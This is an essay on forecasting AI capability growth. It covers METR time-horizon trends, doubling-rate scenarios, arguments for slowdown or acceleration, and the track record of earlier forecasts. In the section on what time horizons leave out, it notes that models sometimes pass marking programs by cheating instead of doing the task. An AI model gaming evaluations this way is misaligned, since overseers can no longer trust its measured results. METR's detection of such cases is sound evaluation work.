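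The evidence is thin, however. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly. Only three countries on the nuclear list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, openly acquired the weapons, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on those three. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10 per cent, so they could not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 4 per cent chance, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that seldom change, so the results may not apply to a technology that changes every few months.

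People often underestimate how quickly small risks add up, which matters for any long plan. If an event that would break a trend has a 3 per cent chance of happening each year, its chance of happening within ten years is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 per cent. A planner might reasonably ignore that risk for next year's budget, but not for a ten-year investment.

Planners can avoid many of the problems that Muehlhauser found by writing forecasts that someone else could score. A company might forecast an 80 per cent chance that, by December 2031, translating a fixed set of documents to today's standard will cost it less than half of today's price. It should also record what a simple extrapolation predicts, so that it can later check whether its own judgement improved on that prediction.

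## What do current AI trends say about five to ten years from now?

The AI trend that people most often extend is METR's time horizon, which measures ability, unlike the cost trends that Farmer and Lafond tested. It is the length of task, measured by the working time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's own rates imply that in five years AI models will complete tasks that would take a person either just under three years or about 9,000 years, depending on which years of data are used.

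### What the main series measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each AI model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The hours a person needs indicate how hard a task is, and models usually finish several times faster.

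The leading model's 50 per cent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 2 hours 17 minutes in August (GPT-5) and about 12 hours in February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models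 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each AI model is, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied for the top score, according to thezvi. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, the index would imply a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's series. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both series rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark.

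Models approach the maximum score on a single benchmark too quickly for it to support a five-year forecast. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023. Researchers later estimated that about 6 per cent of the questions contained errors, which left little room to measure further improvement. An index of several benchmarks can avoid this problem by adding harder tests, but its later scores are then based on different tests from its earlier ones.

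Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. Saying that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. No measure of AI ability is known to work this way. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but weak evidence of how much better.

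Hours look like an exception, since an hour is a real unit. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Five years at four different rates

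A METR fit to models from 2019 onward gives a doubling time of 207 days, and another to models from 2024 onward gives 89 days. Over five years (1,826 days), the first rate produces 8.8 doublings and the second 20.5. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated rates for two shorter periods. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

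| Data behind the rate | Doubling time | Growth in five years | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 207 days | 450-fold | 2.7 working years |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 940-fold | 5.6 working years |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 12,000-fold | 71 working years |
| From 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 1.5 million-fold | 9,000 working years |

All four rates describe real data, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of window. Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories gave better forecasts, which favours 207 days. One reason to use a shorter window is that developers changed their methods in 2024, when they began training models to reason step by step. But two years is very little data. If Farmer and Lafond's simpler formula applied here, misjudging the rate would account for about 70 per cent of the expected squared error in a five-year forecast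 from such a short record.

Fithian's result explains at most part of the fast rate. Leading models passed through the easy stretch below 30 minutes during 2024, but from February 2025 to February 2026 the horizon rose from 50 minutes to 12 hours, all above that stretch, doubling about every 95 days.

Over ten years, even the slowest rate gives a 200,000-fold increase and a horizon of about 1,200 working years. METR counts only tasks that people can't simply split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Nobody could time a person on a 1,200-year task, and it is hard to think of an example. The measure would stop making sense well before then, even if models kept improving.

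### How much a time horizon leaves out

After METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people more than eight hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable measurement of how long people take, so it uses an expert's estimate. Its estimates for the newest models depend on the long tasks, where it has the least evidence.

The result also depends on how METR counts cheating. A model sometimes passes the marking program without doing the task, so METR searches for such attempts and human reviewers re-score them. Suppose a model legitimately completes 45 per cent of tasks of a certain length and passes another 10 per cent by cheating. If the curve is as steep as GPT-5's, counting the cheating as success makes the horizon about 1.6 times as long. That difference matters when comparing two models released a month apart, but it has far less effect on a five-year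 forecast than the window does.

Reliability makes a bigger difference. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted on a forum, in *tdko's Shortform*, that its 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes. That figure and the model's 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes give a k of about 0.8. Extending the same curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report that level because it would need many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the result. But someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised may care more about the 99 per cent horizon than about the 50 per cent horizon usually quoted.

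The tasks are also neater than most jobs: they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people METR times know no more about the background than a new employee would. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, though with less reliable data. It reports similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

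A field that lags by a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings behind. That is a little over two years at one doubling every four months, and almost four years at METR's long-run rate. If the field is growing as fast as the trend, a planner could still use the trend by moving its dates later by that amount.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that top its index. This is a small test at one research institute, but it shows that models with record scores can still fall short at an ordinary job.

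### Why growth might slow

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI, thinks much of the recent growth came from expanding reinforcement learning while it was a small part of training, and that this source of growth is running out. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent of the computing power for training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once it uses half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord also argued, from OpenAI's published charts, that each gain takes far more additional computing through reinforcement learning than through letting a model run for longer when answering.

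One reply to Ord is that better methods keep reducing the computing needed, and that his estimate of the gains comes from a few charts. Growth was still fast in early 2026, after he made the argument, but this does not refute him because he expects a noticeable slowdown only from 2027.

His general point is much stronger over ten years than over five. Suppose a leading training run costs $500 million today, the computing power used in such runs quadruples each year, and a dollar buys 40 per cent more computing each year. After five years, a run would cost about $95 billion, which the largest technology companies could conceivably pay between them. After ten, it would cost about $18 trillion, more than half of the American economy's annual output. Sometime in the second five years, computing power would almost certainly have to grow more slowly, and better methods would have to make up the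 difference.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, bases his case for slower growth on how AI performs inside AI companies. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks of different lengths. Naam interpreted the first figures, which covered January to July 2026, as showing no improvement. He now puts the 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for vague instructions and broken tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are much longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

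OpenAI's newer data, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, are not flat.

| Human time for the task | Agents' success in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task that agents completed 23 per cent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run rate. This assumes that the mix of tasks stayed similar, but researchers may hand over different work as they learn what agents can do.

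Naam replies that progress at 80 per cent success was much slower between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. Both findings can be true, since agents can get better at long tasks while still failing a fifth of quite short ones, perhaps because they misunderstand what a colleague wanted. A constant 33-fold gap would amount to only five doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate, so whether the gap keeps growing matters most. Four months of data from one company are not enough to determine whether it will.

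### Why growth might speed up

AI might also speed up its own development, shortening the wait for each new model. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

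Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains in three steps how a 12-fold gain for staff could only double the pace of progress. She works at METR, but did not take part in the study or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
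2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling it without extra computing therefore takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gives a range of four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more work. She guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as productive.

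If better models speed up research further, progress keeps accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it extends a feedback loop that researchers have observed for about a year at most.

There are several reasons to doubt that the loop is so strong. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, and thezvi suggests some of its faster progress may come from catching up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's faster progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

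OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. If a team of six with agents gets as much done as a team of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, well short of 12 times. In Cotra's model, with equal contributions from compute and methods, that would speed up progress by about 15 per cent. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, and OpenAI's agents may be less useful than Anthropic's, but the answer fits OpenAI's finding of a small increase.

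A slight acceleration or slowdown would be almost impossible to see at first. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months, and each doubling after that takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, the same time, or 10 per cent less.

| Each doubling takes | Time for three doublings | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent longer than the last | 13.2 months | 780-fold |
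| The same time | 12 months | 33,000-fold |
| 10 per cent less than the last | 10.8 months | No limit |

In the last case, the waiting times never add up to more than 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, however many doublings there are. Nothing real grows without limit, so the formula must fail before then, but it doesn't show when. After a year the three paths are only about five weeks apart, less than the usual gap between major releases, so a year of good data would fit all three even though they lead to very different outcomes.

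### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra's own 2020 report, "Bio Anchors", estimated when AI would transform the economy. It compared the computing power needed to train such a system with several biological yardsticks, including the human brain, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years, partly because she had only one serious study to draw on. Later research by Anson Ho and colleagues put the halving time at about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, for several reasons. Most of her other inputs held up well, but this one wrong rate was enough to make the forecast far too slow.

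In August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that AI might have reached a plateau for a while. Making models bigger no longer improved them much, he wrote, and developers were now just tuning them for particular tasks. Within six months the 50 per cent time horizon was five times as long. By November 2026, models had surpassed people at much of mathematics, according to Mother Jones, and an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous unsolved problems. Newport was right that the gains would come from later stages of training, but they were much larger than he expected. They have been largest where a program can check the answer, which partly supports his view that they would be narrower than before.

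Panels of forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would be about 13 per cent in mid-2022, but it was 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

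Other forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. That August, commenters in tdo's thread pointed out that progress was behind the scenario, which required a score of 85 per cent on a programming benchmark by the end of the month, but the best score was 75 per cent. One of its curves reached an 80 per cent time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and a commenter could not see how any model would get there that year from GPT-5's 25 minutes. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early on this measure.

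Whether *AI 2027* is still ahead of events depends on the measure. Naam calculates that it overestimates the length of real research tasks by more than 100 times. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic puts events several months ahead of the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the field very closely, has been wrong in both directions. In 2025 he gave serious weight to a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours by August, but it turned out to be a little over two. He was too cautious about this year, expecting AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, as thezvi notes.

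### The range of current forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his forecasts later after *AI 2027* came out, but in November 2026 he said that rapid AI self-improvement seemed likely to begin in 2027 after all. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in spring 2026 when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. For superforecasters, the median year was 2047.

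The two forecasts describe different events. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could speed up its own development long before it met that standard in law or teaching. But the gap between the forecasts is too wide for definitions alone to explain. The institute's panel also answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and the record of such panels in forecasting benchmarks suggests that its dates may be too late.

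Governments have mostly declined to choose a single forecast. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio and supported by some 30 countries, treats both a slowdown and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as plausible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out four scenarios to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and ruled out none. Such wide ranges give a planner little to act on, but they fairly reflect the evidence, which fits all three rows of the table of doublings.

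In March 2025, just before he joined Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini argued for wide margins of error in predicting the progress of language models. He wrote that he would not be surprised if they did most or all intellectual work better than experts within three to five years, or if in five years they were only cheaper and somewhat better. He considered neither extreme likely. Carlini, who once dismissed language models as toys, advises anyone who believes they have a fundamental limit to write down now what a model would have to do to prove them wrong.

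He set a similar test for the fast path. He would become much more sceptical if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one. Developers now do this routinely, so this reason for doubt no longer applies.

His comparison for the slow path is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in its first three years and fourfold in the next four. An intelligent observer in the mid-1960s, extrapolating from the record of space flights, might have expected people on Mars within a couple of decades. The trend broke first in the budget, so the observer couldn't have seen the change coming from the flights alone. AI forecasters should therefore watch how much developers can afford to spend on computing as closely as they watch their models' scores.
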